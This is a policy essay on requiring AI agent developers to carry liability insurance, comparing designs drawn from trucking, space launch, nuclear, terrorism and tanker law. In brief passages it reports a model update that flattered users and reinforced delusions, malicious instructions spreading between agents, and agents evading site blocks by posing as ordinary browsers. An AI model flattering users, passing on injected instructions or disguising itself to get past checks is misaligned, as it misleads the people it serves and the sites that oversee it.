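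OpenAI and Anthropic have explored setting up captives, which are insurance companies that a business owns and uses to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use captives for some risks. A captive can pass part of the risk to outside reinsurers, but the parent company's own money covers the rest. A regulator would therefore need to check how much money a captive holds before accepting its policy as proof of cover.

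### How a mandate could become a ban

Insurance Europe, which represents European insurers, opposed compulsory AI cover in its response to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive. It argued that compulsory insurance works only in "mature and homogeneous markets", where insurers have enough data, compete, want to sell the cover and can buy enough reinsurance.

The market for AI agents does not yet meet these conditions. Insurers have few past claims on which to base prices, only a handful of specialists sell affirmative cover, and many larger insurers are preparing to withdraw. Insurers' opposition to a mandate carries some weight because a mandate would bring them customers. But it could also limit their freedom to refuse customers and exclude risks, which gives them a reason to resist it.

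Insurance Europe's other objections apply less to a narrow law. It says that AI has too many uses for one rule and that AI, unlike cars, has no register showing who operates it. A law limited to AI agents that make purchases would cover risks that are more alike, and Senator Warner's draft bill would create a federal register of some agent providers.

Faure and Li say lawmakers should require financial security only when the market clearly offers enough of it. The developer whose agent earns $400,000 a year illustrates the danger. After subtracting the cost of its safeguard and the remaining expected harm, the agent is worth $250,000 a year to society. If the law requires $10 million of insurance and nobody will sell it, the developer has to close and society loses that benefit. The same happens if a cautious insurer charges more than the $350,000 the developer has left after paying for the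 safeguard.

When insurance is mandatory, losing access to it can stop companies from operating. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. In 2012 the United States and its allies cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude, and CSIS says Iran's exports fell sharply because the tankers could not unload. Governments did this deliberately, but insurers that withdrew for commercial reasons would have the same effect on anyone who needed insurance to operate.

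If AIUC were the only insurer willing to offer a developer $10 million in cover, its audit would decide whether the developer could stay in business. Faure and Li call insurers in this position "de facto licensors". A company that loses its self-insurance certificate from the California DMV can get a hearing, but an insurer need not offer one. Insurers also pay for an agent's failures without sharing in its benefits, so they have a reason to turn down agents that are useful but hard to assess. A rejected developer might also question AIUC's independence, because its investors include a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

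If the law let insurers keep their exclusions, more of them would sell policies, but a developer could then comply by buying a policy that covered almost nothing.

### Would a mandate bring in more insurers?

Supporters of compulsory insurance can answer that insurers enter a market when they know customers have to buy. The California road tests offer some support, since cover for them became much easier to arrange within a few years. But insurers there could build on ordinary motor policies, and manufacturers could use a bond or self-insurance instead of buying cover.

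Lack of demand does not seem to be the main problem for AI insurance. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 90% of corporate insurance buyers said they needed cover for AI risks. Armilla says large customers already ask AI vendors for proof of insurance. A mandate would still help insurers by producing claims data faster and by bringing in careful companies that might otherwise not insure, which reduces adverse selection. But it would not reduce accumulation risk, the main reason insurers are reluctant to offer large limits.

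Trout and colleagues think cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. China is trying to increase the supply of cover without compulsion. Guidelines issued in March 2026 make AI a priority for specialized insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves. A state-controlled insurer there already sells cover for generative AI, but it applies to copyright and reputation claims rather than agents' mistakes.

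The evidence better supports phasing a requirement in. Specialists already offer limits from about $5 million to $50 million, so a law could begin within that range and apply first to the kinds of agent that several unrelated insurers will cover. Regulators could use Insurance Europe's conditions as a test before extending the requirement. The Big "I" reports a prediction that insurers will write some blanket exclusions and others that leave AI use covered if customers disclose it and auditors can check it. The law could reasonably start with companies whose AI use meets those disclosure and auditing conditions. Raising the required amounts on fixed dates would be riskier, because the higher amounts could take effect before anyone sold enough cover.

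### Whom does self-insurance favor?

Accepting proof of financial security other than insurance is the most direct answer to the objection that a mandate could become a ban. Faure and Li note that international conventions on compulsory financial security never restrict it to insurance. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but could pay enormous damages from its own assets.

The option to self-insure mainly helps large companies. Alphabet could meet a $1 billion requirement by filing audited accounts. The developer with $1 million would still have to buy cover from one of the few insurers in the market, at a price that includes a charge for uncertainty. A self-insured rival bears its own expected losses but avoids that charge, so its advantage grows if insurers become more cautious and raise it. Some small developers might respond by selling themselves to a larger company.

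Allowing self-insurance keeps a law from shutting down the largest developers, but it does little for the small ones that are most likely to be unable to pay the damages they owe.

Afroze proposes mutual insurance pools as an alternative that would include smaller companies. In 1855, British shipowners facing new liabilities that insurers would not cover formed a club whose members paid one another's claims. Twelve such clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Afroze would create similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and human resources. Companies above a set size, such as 10,000 AI-assisted employment decisions a year, would have to join, and members with better safety practices would pay less.

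Shipowners can share losses because their ships seldom sink at the same time. If most members of an AI pool used the same model, one fault could leave them all needing money from the pool at once.

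## How large should the required amount be?

A developer sells a shopping agent to 100,000 people, each of whom lets it spend up to $500 a month. A faulty update makes the agent buy unwanted goods that sellers won't take back, and every user loses $200, for a total loss of $20 million. We assume the developer is liable for all of it, has no money of its own, and carries an insurance policy that pays up to $5 million per incident.

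How much the users receive depends on how incidents are counted. If the whole update counts as one incident, the insurer pays $5 million, or $50 per user. If each user's loss counts as a separate incident, every loss is far below the per-incident limit and the insurer pays the full $20 million, or $200 per user. An aggregate limit of $10 million would reduce the payment to $100 per user.

A deductible can reverse the result. If the developer pays the first $1,000 of each incident, the insurer owes nothing on a separate $200 loss, so the users do better if there was only one incident.

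| How the losses count | Other terms | Insurer pays | Each user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | None | $5 million | $50 |
| One incident | $1,000 deductible per incident | $5 million | $50 |
| 100,000 incidents | None | $20 million | $200 |
| 100,000 incidents | $10 million aggregate limit | $10 million | $100 |
| 100,000 incidents | $1,000 deductible per incident | Nothing | Nothing |

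A law that required "$5 million per incident" and left the other terms to insurers could therefore give these users anything from nothing to full compensation.

### What counts as one event?

Most policies contain an aggregation clause, under which the insurer treats related losses as one. Trout and colleagues quote typical wording, such as "related, repeated or continuing acts" and "related errors". The 100,000 unwanted purchases would probably count as related errors, so each user would get $50.

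If a policy doesn't say how to count events, a court has to decide. Most US courts count causes and would treat the update as one event, but a minority count injuries and would treat it as 100,000. New York courts ask whether the losses were close together in time and place and part of an unbroken chain of events. That test suits a highway pile-up better than a software update, because the users may live in every state and lose their money on different days.

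How a policy defines "occurrence" can change the payout by billions of dollars. When hijacked planes destroyed the Twin Towers in 2001, the leaseholder had about $3.5 billion of property cover per occurrence and argued that there had been two. Some insurers had agreed to wording that combined all losses from "one series of similar causes", so the attacks counted as a single occurrence for them. Other insurers had not defined the term, and a jury decided that nine of them owed payment for two occurrences.

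The US Code of Federal Regulations defines an accident in trucking to include "continuous or repeated exposure to the same conditions". Under a law for agents that copied this phrase, the faulty update would probably count as one event, but harder cases would remain. If an attacker uses the same flaw to rob different users over six weeks, a lawyer could argue for one event, six weekly events or thousands.

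Trout and colleagues suggest that policies name the factor that links losses, for example by stating whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss. A statute could likewise treat all losses from one software version, or from one attacker's campaign, as one event. Insurers would then know the most they could owe for a single event. But a fixed limit would cover a smaller share of the loss as the developer gained users, so the required amount would have to grow with the number of users.

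### Four ways to set the amount

Existing US laws set amounts in at least four ways, and we can apply each to the shopping agent. Suppose the average user spends $150 a month through it, so the agent handles $180 million a year. If one fault made it waste every user's full limit for a month, the loss would be $50 million.

The required amount can be **a flat sum**. For example, the $750,000 federal minimum for ordinary freight stays the same however many trucks a company runs. FMCSA (2026) reports that this minimum took effect on January 1, 1985. Adjusted for general inflation, it would have been about $2.2 million in 2024, and adjusted for medical costs, about $3.7 million.

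Whether $750,000 is still enough depends on whether one looks at the share of crashes that exceed it or the share of losses. A government study in 2013 estimated that fewer than 1% of truck and bus crashes cause losses above the minimum. In the same year, the Trucking Alliance, a group of freight companies that wants a higher minimum, examined 8,692 of its members' settlements. If every company had carried only $750,000 in coverage, 42% of the money owed would have been uninsured. Both findings can be true because a few very severe crashes can account for a large share of the cost. FMCSA has not verified the Trucking Alliance's figures.

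The agency considered raising the minimum in 2014 and received almost 2,200 comments, but gave up in 2017 because it had too little data on costs and benefits. It still lacks the data. According to Overdrive's *Liability insurance hike?*, FMCSA has asked for anonymized records of individual claims but has failed to get them. A bill announced in April 2026 would raise the minimum to $5 million (Office of Rep. Derek Tran, *Representatives Tran, García Lead Bill to Strengthen Protections for Truck Crash Victims*). A law for AI agents could avoid some of these problems by adjusting its amounts for inflation automatically and requiring insurers to report their claims from the start.

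For the shopping agent, $750,000 would pay each user $7.50. The same rule would be far too strict for a new developer whose 100 users could together lose at most $50,000 in a month. That developer would have to buy 15 times as much cover as it could need.

**The required amount can be a share of the money handled.** People who handle the funds of a US employee benefit plan, such as a pension plan, generally need a fidelity bond, which repays the plan if they steal from it. According to the Department of Labor, the bond must equal at least 10% of the funds the person handled in the previous year, with a minimum of $1,000. The department can require at most $500,000 per plan, or $1 million if the plan holds the employer's own securities.

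Ten percent of the shopping agent's $180 million is $18 million, which would pay each user $180. With the $500,000 cap, each would get $5. Under the cap, the required amount stops growing once someone handles more than $5 million, and most successful agents that make payments would quickly pass that point.

The formula also uses last year's figures. If the agent had 10,000 similar users last year and has 100,000 now, the rule would require only $1.8 million even without the cap. Money handled is also a poor measure for agents that do other work. For example, a coding agent that can delete a company's database may never handle money.

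A law that borrowed the formula would also need to change what the bond covers. Zurich North America's *Handle employee benefit funds?* (2025) lists theft, embezzlement, forgery and similar acts as the acts covered. A faulty update is none of these, so a bond with the usual wording would pay the users nothing.

A regulator can estimate the required amount case by case, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for commercial rocket launches in the United States. Companies need an FAA license to launch, and the FAA sets the insurance required for each licensed activity by estimating the "maximum probable loss". For harm to outsiders, this is the largest loss that has at least a 1-in-10-million chance of happening. For damage to government property, the threshold is 1 in 100,000. Federal law caps the required cover at $500 million for outsiders' claims and $100 million for government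 property. If insurers will not sell that much at a reasonable cost, the company needs only as much as they will sell at such a cost.

To apply this to the shopping agent, a regulator would need a list of possible losses and their chances. The figures below are invented.

| What goes wrong | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A fault reaches 1,000 users before the developer notices | 1 in 20 | $200,000 |
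| A faulty update reaches all 100,000 users | 1 in 200 | $20 million |
| An attacker makes the agent spend every user's full limit | 1 in 10,000 | $50 million |

The choice of threshold affects the required amount as much as the estimate of the risk does. The developer would need $200,000 of cover with a threshold of 1 in 100, $20 million with a threshold of 1 in 1,000, and $50 million with the FAA's threshold for outsiders.

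This method gives developers a reason to limit the damage from a fault. Suppose the developer sends each update to 1,000 users a week before the rest. If that reliably catches faulty updates, the second loss falls from $20 million to $200,000, and so does the cover required at a threshold of 1 in 1,000. The flat sum and the share of money handled would not change.

The probabilities are hard to estimate for AI agents. The FAA can calculate where debris would fall and how many people live there, but nobody can yet say whether a faulty update is a 1-in-200 or a 1-in-2,000 event. Separate estimates for each company also take expert time. The FAA deals with a small number of launch companies, whereas about 456,000 freight carriers have to file proof of cover with FMCSA. A regulator could probably assess the largest agent developers one by one, but not every startup.

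**Tiers by risk.** The trucking rules also vary the amount by cargo, so a regulator needs to know only what a truck is carrying to set its requirement. Most trucks need $750,000 of cover, those carrying oil and some other hazardous materials need $1 million, and those carrying the most dangerous materials, such as explosives in bulk, need $5 million.

If a law used these amounts, it might require $750,000 for agents that only recommend purchases, $1 million for agents that spend within a fixed limit, and $5 million for agents with unrestricted access to an account. The shopping agent would fall in the middle tier, and each user would receive $10. The required amount would be higher for riskier kinds of agent but would not increase with the number of users.

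Tiers based on Boddy and Joseph's proposed measure of "agency" would have the same weakness, because two identical agents would score the same even if one had 100 users and the other 100,000.

| Method | Required cover for the shopping agent | Each user receives after a $200 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Flat sum, as for trucks | $750,000 | $7.50 |
| 10% of money handled, with the pension cap | $500,000 | $5 |
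| 10% of money handled, without a cap | $18 million | $180 |
| Maximum probable loss, threshold of 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | $200 |
| Maximum probable loss, threshold of 1 in 10 million | $50 million | $200 |
| Tiers, with the trucking amounts | $1 million | $10 |

The table treats each amount as the total available for one event and assumes that the policy or bond covers mistakes.

For agents that spend money, a simpler formula could capture most of what the case-by-case method measures. Multiplying the monthly spending limit per user by the number of users gives the most the agent could waste in a month, which is $50 million for the shopping agent. A law could require cover for a fixed share of that amount, and a lower share if the developer releases updates in stages. At 40%, the shopping agent would need $20 million of cover, which is within the limits insurers now sell, and the developer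 with 100 users would need $20,000.

The formula works only if the limit is reliable, so software outside the AI model would have to enforce the limit. Agents that delete data or cancel contracts need another measure, and tiers based on their permissions may be the best available start.

### Who should carry the cover?

The developer is the natural candidate to insure losses from a fault like the one in the update. It wrote the update, can release updates in stages, and can buy one policy instead of leaving 100,000 people to insure losses of a few hundred dollars each. A business that deploys an agent should be responsible for the risks it adds, for example by raising a spending limit or switching off an approval step, because the developer may not know about these changes and cannot price them.

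A law could instead require the model provider, the developer and the deployer each to carry $20 million of cover. That would mean $60 million of cover for a loss that victims can recover only once. The total premium might not triple, since each insurer would expect to pay only part of the claims. But each insurer would need to hold capital in reserve and pay lawyers to argue that another insurer's customer was at fault. Cover for agents is scarce, so tripling the amount used for one risk would leave less for other companies.

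Space-launch law avoids this duplication. The launch company's policy must also protect its customers, its contractors and the government. All these parties, including the launch company, agree not to sue one another over their own losses. A policy for the shopping agent could likewise cover the model provider and any business that deploys the agent with its limits unchanged. A victim could then claim from the same insurer, whichever company was at fault.

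Another solution is exclusive liability, where only one company in the supply chain is liable to victims. Trout and colleagues note that this company can generally still recover from whoever caused the loss. That right may be worth little for AI agents, because model providers cap their liability by contract. CSIS reports that even large companies accept terms from model providers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few providers. If a law made the developer exclusively liable without overriding those caps, a model provider could cause a large loss and pay almost none of it.

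The best arrangement is probably one required policy that the developer buys to cover the whole chain, with extra cover only for deployers that change the agent's limits. This would work for a fault in a single agent, but a fault in the underlying model is harder to cover because it can affect thousands of developers at once.

### When one fault reaches thousands of policies

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agent developers for $5 million each, and each has a 1% chance a year of a loss that uses up its policy. The insurer expects to pay $50 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never have more than 20 in a year, so it can plan for a bad year of about $100 million.

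If all 1,000 developers use the same model and the only serious risk is a fault in that model, again with a 1% chance each year, the average payout is still $50 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in the year of the fault. It has to hold or buy access to 50 times as much capital as before, and premiums have to cover the cost of that capital.

The real market is between these two cases, though uncomfortably close to the second. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the business market for access to AI models, according to Trout and colleagues, and three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing infrastructure that agents need. A change to one model can spread quickly. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions.

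Losses can also occur at the same time without a shared supplier. A court ruling that makes developers liable for a new kind of harm would increase the expected claims on every policy. A malicious instruction could pass from agent to agent, as researchers have shown in experiments. Agents from different companies might also react to one another in a loop, like the trading programs that have caused sudden stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues say that such interactions have not yet caused a catastrophic loss, and estimate that no more than 50 people study them full time.

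Some features of the market limit the danger. Each provider offers several models that tend to fail in different ways. Providers also fix flaws quickly, which leaves less time for losses to build up. Most developers keep a backup model from another provider, but this helps mainly when the first model stops working. If that model keeps running and buys the wrong goods, the developer may not switch until the money has been spent.

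Trout and colleagues recommend that policies exclude losses from failures at the model provider until insurers can estimate them. If a law requiring financial security allows this exclusion, the required policy will not cover the kind of fault that harms the most people. If the law forbids it, insurers may refuse to sell the policy. The exclusion would also lead to disputes over whether the model or the developer's settings caused a loss.

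A law could resolve this by letting the developer's insurer pay the victims of either kind of fault, then recover losses caused by the model from a separate fund for widespread failures. Nuclear power and terrorism insurance offer two designs for such a fund.

### How the nuclear industry shares a large loss

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers:

1. The operator's own insurance pays first. Each site with a large reactor must carry $500 million of cover.
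2. If that runs out, all the operators of large reactors pay, whichever of them had the accident. The charge is up to about $158 million per reactor for each accident, and an operator need not pay more than about $25 million per reactor in a year. With about 95 reactors, this layer is worth about $15 billion. Trout and colleagues give a figure of about $13 billion, which matches the charge before its last inflation adjustment, in 2023.
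3. The Act caps the industry's liability for an accident at the sum of the first two layers. Congress has promised to consider how to compensate victims for anything above that, but it has not set money aside.

If an accident cost $2 billion, the operator's insurer would pay $500 million and the operators of the 95 reactors would share the other $1.5 billion, at about $16 million per reactor. Operators do not pay into this second layer in advance, so it costs them little in normal years. The shared layer also gives each operator a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

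CSIS prefers this structure to terrorism insurance as a model for AI but doubts that it would transfer easily. The United States has roughly 100 commercial reactors, at known sites and under one regulator, and an accident happens in one place. A fault in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies in every industry, and the companies might not agree that a single event had caused them.

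Those differences matter less if the law applies the layers to model providers instead of to everyone who uses an agent. Only a few companies provide the most advanced models, and a regulator could easily identify them. CSIS describes a possible AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. The private cover alone would exceed the $300 million that OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. With five providers, a $20 billion fund would require up to $4 billion from each, about 25 times the charge per reactor.

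### How terrorism insurance works

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. Trout and colleagues describe how airlines and builders then could not meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded aircraft and halted major construction projects. They put the total economic loss from the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. They fear that insurers would withdraw from AI in the same way after a disaster.

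Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) of 2002, which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and has the government pay part of the largest losses. Under the 2019 renewal, the government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies that the event was an act of terrorism and the insurance industry's losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer bears a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the losses above that. Payments stop when total losses for the year reach $100 billion. Weil points out that Congress could change this cap to fit a different risk.

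For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million of terrorism losses would bear the first $200 million. The government would pay $400 million of the remaining $500 million, so the insurer would bear $300 million in total. The Treasury can recover some of its payments through a surcharge on businesses' insurance policies.

TRIA can apply to a cyberattack if the Treasury secretary certifies it as terrorism, but it would not apply to a faulty update, which is an accident. A version for AI would therefore need its own trigger. CSIS wants Congress to define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the combined losses must be and who decides. It cites the dispute over about $1.4 billion between the drug company Merck and its insurers after NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack. The insurers argued that a policy exclusion for acts of war applied, and the parties did not settle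 until January 2024.

### Could AI developers cover one another?

Trout and colleagues propose that the companies building the most advanced models set up a mutual insurer, as the nuclear industry has done with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The mutual could set safety conditions, inspect its members and pay for safety research that no single company would fund.

Each member of the mutual would have its own model, so a fault in one would not automatically lead to claims from the others, as it could in a pool of companies that use the same model. But the mutual would have very few members, and one claim could use up most of its money. The members are also direct competitors and might hesitate to let an insurer partly owned by their rivals inspect their unreleased models. Some shocks, such as a disaster that made customers and investors abandon AI, would affect all the members at once.

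Weil suggests shared residual liability, which would work much like the second nuclear layer. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, every other frontier developer would owe a share. For example, if a developer caused $100 billion of harm and could pay only $30 billion, and four others each owed up to $10 billion, victims would receive $70 billion instead of $30 billion. Unlike membership in a mutual, this would be a legal duty, so a developer could not avoid it by refusing to join.

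The arrangement gives developers a reason to watch one another but no power to stop a reckless competitor. A careful company could owe $10 billion for a model it had never seen. The proposal would be fairer if it included inspections or higher shares for companies that regulators or insurers considered riskier.

No pool of this kind could pay for a catastrophe that cost trillions of dollars. For those risks, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when a developer caused a small harm but could easily have caused a disaster, so that the developer pays for the risk it took.

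Suppose a developer's testing practices create a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer would go bankrupt long before paying $1 trillion. If the same practices cause a provable near miss about once in 50 years, an award of $5 billion for each near miss would cost the developer $100 million a year on average. The developer would have a reason to spend up to that amount on safer tests.

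Courts would struggle to calculate such an award, because it depends on the chance of an event that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the near miss had caused $10 million of damage, the $5 billion award would be 500 times the compensation. California and some other states bar insurers from paying punitive damages, so compulsory insurance would not help a developer that could not afford them. Trout and colleagues note that other scholars would limit punitive damages for AI catastrophes to make the remaining liability easier to insure.

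### Do public backstops subsidize risk?

A government guarantee can make developers less careful. Suppose the government promises to cover AI losses between $15 billion and $100 billion, and there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a loss of at least $100 billion. The guarantee costs taxpayers $85 million a year on average. If a developer spent $20 million to halve that chance, it would save taxpayers $42.5 million, but it would get none of that saving if it paid nothing for the guarantee.

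Trout and colleagues make this criticism of TRIA, under which insurers pay the government nothing in advance for its protection. They call it "a straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has led to less care. They consider Price-Anderson a better model because the nuclear industry pays the first two layers, and they say the program has earned the government a modest profit. But Price-Anderson also contains a subsidy, since its cap on liability leaves victims or taxpayers with the cost of the worst accidents.

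The main argument for a guarantee is that the government would probably pay after a catastrophe anyway, as it did after September 11. If developers and insurers already expect a rescue, they are being subsidized even without a law. A formal guarantee would at least let the government charge them for this protection and require safety measures in return.

CSIS also argues that if private insurers can cover AI, a federal backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. This overlooks that the guarantee might lead developers to take more risk in every year before a disaster. The $85 million a year in the example is a real cost even if the disaster never happens.

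A government backstop is easier to defend if developers pay a premium for it and bear large losses themselves before it applies. The government cannot yet set that premium with any confidence, because nobody has enough data on AI losses. CSIS therefore recommends that Congress prepare the backstop now but wait to calibrate it until a national database of AI incidents provides some evidence.

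## How would a requirement be checked and enforced?

To enforce a financial security requirement, a regulator needs a rule on what the requirement applies to, a responsible party it can find, proof of cover, warning when the cover ends, and a penalty. The *1992 International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage*, as published by the Centre for International Law, provides all of these for oil tankers, but almost none of them exist for AI agents.

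| What a regulator needs | Oil tankers | AI agents at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A rule on who needs cover | Ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk | None specific to agents |
| A responsible party | The ship's registered owner | No general register |
| Proof of cover | A government certificate based on the insurer's confirmation | No standard certificate, though some customers ask for proof |
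| Warning of cancellation | Cover normally continues for three months after the authorities receive notice | Whatever the policy provides |
| A penalty | The ship may not trade, and ports must make sure it has cover | Some websites block agents, but not for lack of cover |

### Which agents need cover?

A law that required cover for each agent would be hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably count agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that is asked to speed up the internet connection. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap agents that shut down when they finish. Lawyers could count all of this as one agent or as dozens.

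The tanker rule avoids a similar problem by basing the requirement on what a ship carries. A law for agents could base it on what a company's agents can do, such as make payments, sign contracts or delete other people's data. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) similarly describes identifiers as most justified when an AI system makes financial transactions or contacts people. Arbel and colleagues would eventually regulate all agents that take economically significant actions, but they also describe a lighter version for areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

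For agents that spend money, the law could base the threshold on their combined spending limits. A threshold of $50,000 a month would exempt a developer whose 100 users can each spend up to $500 a month. The law would have to count companies under common ownership together, or a large developer could stay below the threshold by dividing its customers among subsidiaries. Some cases will always fall close to the threshold. For example, the tanker Alfa 1 was carrying three cargoes when it sank, and their weights in the CML CMI Database add up to about 2,034 tonnes.

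### Who is responsible for an agent?

A license plate links a car to its owner. Linking an agent to a person or company requires confirming that party's identity and then connecting the agent's actions to it, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls identity binding. Existing tools do only part of this. A website login identifies the account an agent is using, but the account may be under a false name. The login also doesn't connect the agent to its actions elsewhere or to other agents it creates. Internet addresses are no better, since they change and many users may share one.

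Most agents are harder to identify than they need to be. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents and found that only seven publish stable names and address ranges that a website could check. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm where they came from. The signature identifies the product but not the customer using it.

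Several researchers have proposed registers or identifiers for AI agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developers and its deployer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarizes a registration plan by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and would offer legal protections to encourage registration.

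Arbel and colleagues would go further and have agents act through companies that people own but AI systems run. A public register would list each company's owners, the cryptographic keys its agents use, and limits on the agents' authority, such as "may commit up to $10,000". A seller could check an agent's signature and authority in a fraction of a second, much as browsers check websites' certificates. The seller would not normally learn the owner's name, but investigators could.

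To support a financial security requirement, each entry in a register of this kind would also need the insurer's name, the amount of cover and its expiry date. Senator Warner's draft bill would create a register without requiring cover.

Work on technical standards is at an early stage. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project would study how to trace an agent's actions to the human who delegated authority to it, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the proposal drew more than 600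 formal responses.

### Proof of cover and notice of cancellation

A tanker's insurer confirms the cover in a document called a "blue card", which a government uses to issue the certificate that the ship carries. An agent could carry a digital equivalent. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents attach signed labels to their web requests stating which agent is making the request, on whose behalf and for what purpose. Another label could point to a certificate of insurance.

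Whoever issues the certificate needs a reason to check the facts. Chan and colleagues describe how TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did no checking. One study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than sites it had not certified. An insurer that certifies its own cover has more at stake than TrustARC did.

A digital certificate also lets payment networks act on a cancellation within seconds, but victims need the insurer to remain responsible for longer, in case the developer keeps running the agent. If an insurer canceled the shopping agent's policy on June 1, a law could let payment networks refuse the agent that day and still require the insurer to pay compensation for anything the agent did before September 1. The tanker convention applies the same three-month rule to changes that reduce cover below the required level. A similar rule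 for agents would stop an insurer from adding a broad AI exclusion mid-year without warning.

### Could platforms turn uninsured agents away?

The tanker rules are effective partly because tankers have to dock. A government that has joined the convention must ensure that every large tanker using its ports has cover, wherever the ship is registered. An owner from a country outside the convention can ask a member state for a certificate. *Nairobi International Convention on the Removal of Wrecks*, by the marine insurer Skuld, describes the same arrangement under a treaty on wrecks.

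An AI agent has no single port, but it usually depends on other companies that could ask for proof:

- Payment networks could refuse purchases by uninsured agents. They would have no control over an agent that deletes data or cancels a contract.
- App stores could check an agent before consumers install it, but many agents run on websites or inside business software.
- Cloud hosts could shut down an agent completely. They often know little about what it is doing.
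- Websites see the action itself, but only if they recognize that the visitor is an agent.

Payment networks are the most promising place to start, because they are already building systems to recognize agents. Hua and colleagues describe Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which produce evidence that a customer authorized an agent's purchase. Neither provides compensation if the agent makes a mistake, but proof of insurance could be sent with that evidence.

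Businesses already demand proof of insurance even when no law requires it, and CSIS notes that customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot provide it. Arbel and colleagues argue that this is not enough for agents, because people harmed by an agent in an accident never had a chance to refuse to deal with it. They add that some agents will present false credentials, some buyers and sellers prefer anonymity, and others would rather not check because it costs money. They would therefore require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check could share liability for the harm.

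Websites already turn many AI agents away, but in a way that rewards agents for hiding what they are. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refuses a visitor that identifies itself as an AI agent. Most of these refusals appear in no published policy, and they disappear when the agent claims to be an ordinary browser. A certificate of insurance could give agents a reason to identify themselves if sites admitted those that carried one. But an uninsured agent could still pose as a human customer, so a law would also need to penalize that.

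### The cost to small developers and the power of platforms

Compliance has fixed costs that are hardest on small companies. Suppose registration, certificates and record-keeping cost $20,000 a year. That is 20 cents per user for the shopping agent with 100,000 users, but $200 per user for the developer with 100. It would help to exempt the smallest developers and to have a single certificate that every platform must accept, as members of the tanker convention must accept one another's certificates. Without a common certificate, a developer might have to meet different insurance conditions for each payment network, app store and cloud host.

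Enforcing the requirement would also give platforms more power over their competitors. A company that runs an app store and sells its own agent could demand more insurance from rival agents than the law requires. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that a few intermediaries already make most of the decisions to refuse agents, so their mistakes could affect much of the web.

Shared liability would make platforms even more cautious. Suppose a payment network earns $2 on a $1,000 purchase but owes the full $1,000 if the purchase goes wrong and the agent's certificate was invalid. The network loses money if more than 1 in 500 purchases by such agents go wrong, so it would probably refuse any agent whose certificate was in doubt. A law could reduce this caution by protecting platforms from liability if they make a reasonable check, and by requiring platforms to accept any valid certificate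 and explain each refusal.

Identifying an agent's owner also reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that attackers could use identifiers to find valuable targets. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and reveal it only when someone has a legitimate need, such as a legal claim.

### Holding the money until the agent finishes

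Some schemes would build financial security into each transaction, which leaves less for a regulator to check. The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, is one of them. In their example, a customer named Andy wants an agent to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars:

1. Andy's assistant and the exchange service agree on the task, a deadline, a $2 fee and a test of success. Both sign the agreement.
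2. The $2 goes into escrow.
3. The service asks for the $10. An underwriter assesses the risk, asks Andy for a $0.20 premium and tells the service to post $1 as collateral.
4. If Andy pays and the service posts the collateral, Andy has cover. If either refuses, the job can continue only if Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk.
5. The $10 is released once the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter have approved.
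6. The service makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt, which an evaluator compares with the agreement.
7. If the exchange succeeded, the service receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed in a way the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and claims his loss up to the policy limit. The service may lose its collateral.

Hua and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. A typical job involved about $55, and the average chance of failure was 15%. They chose these figures to stress the system, not to match real agents.

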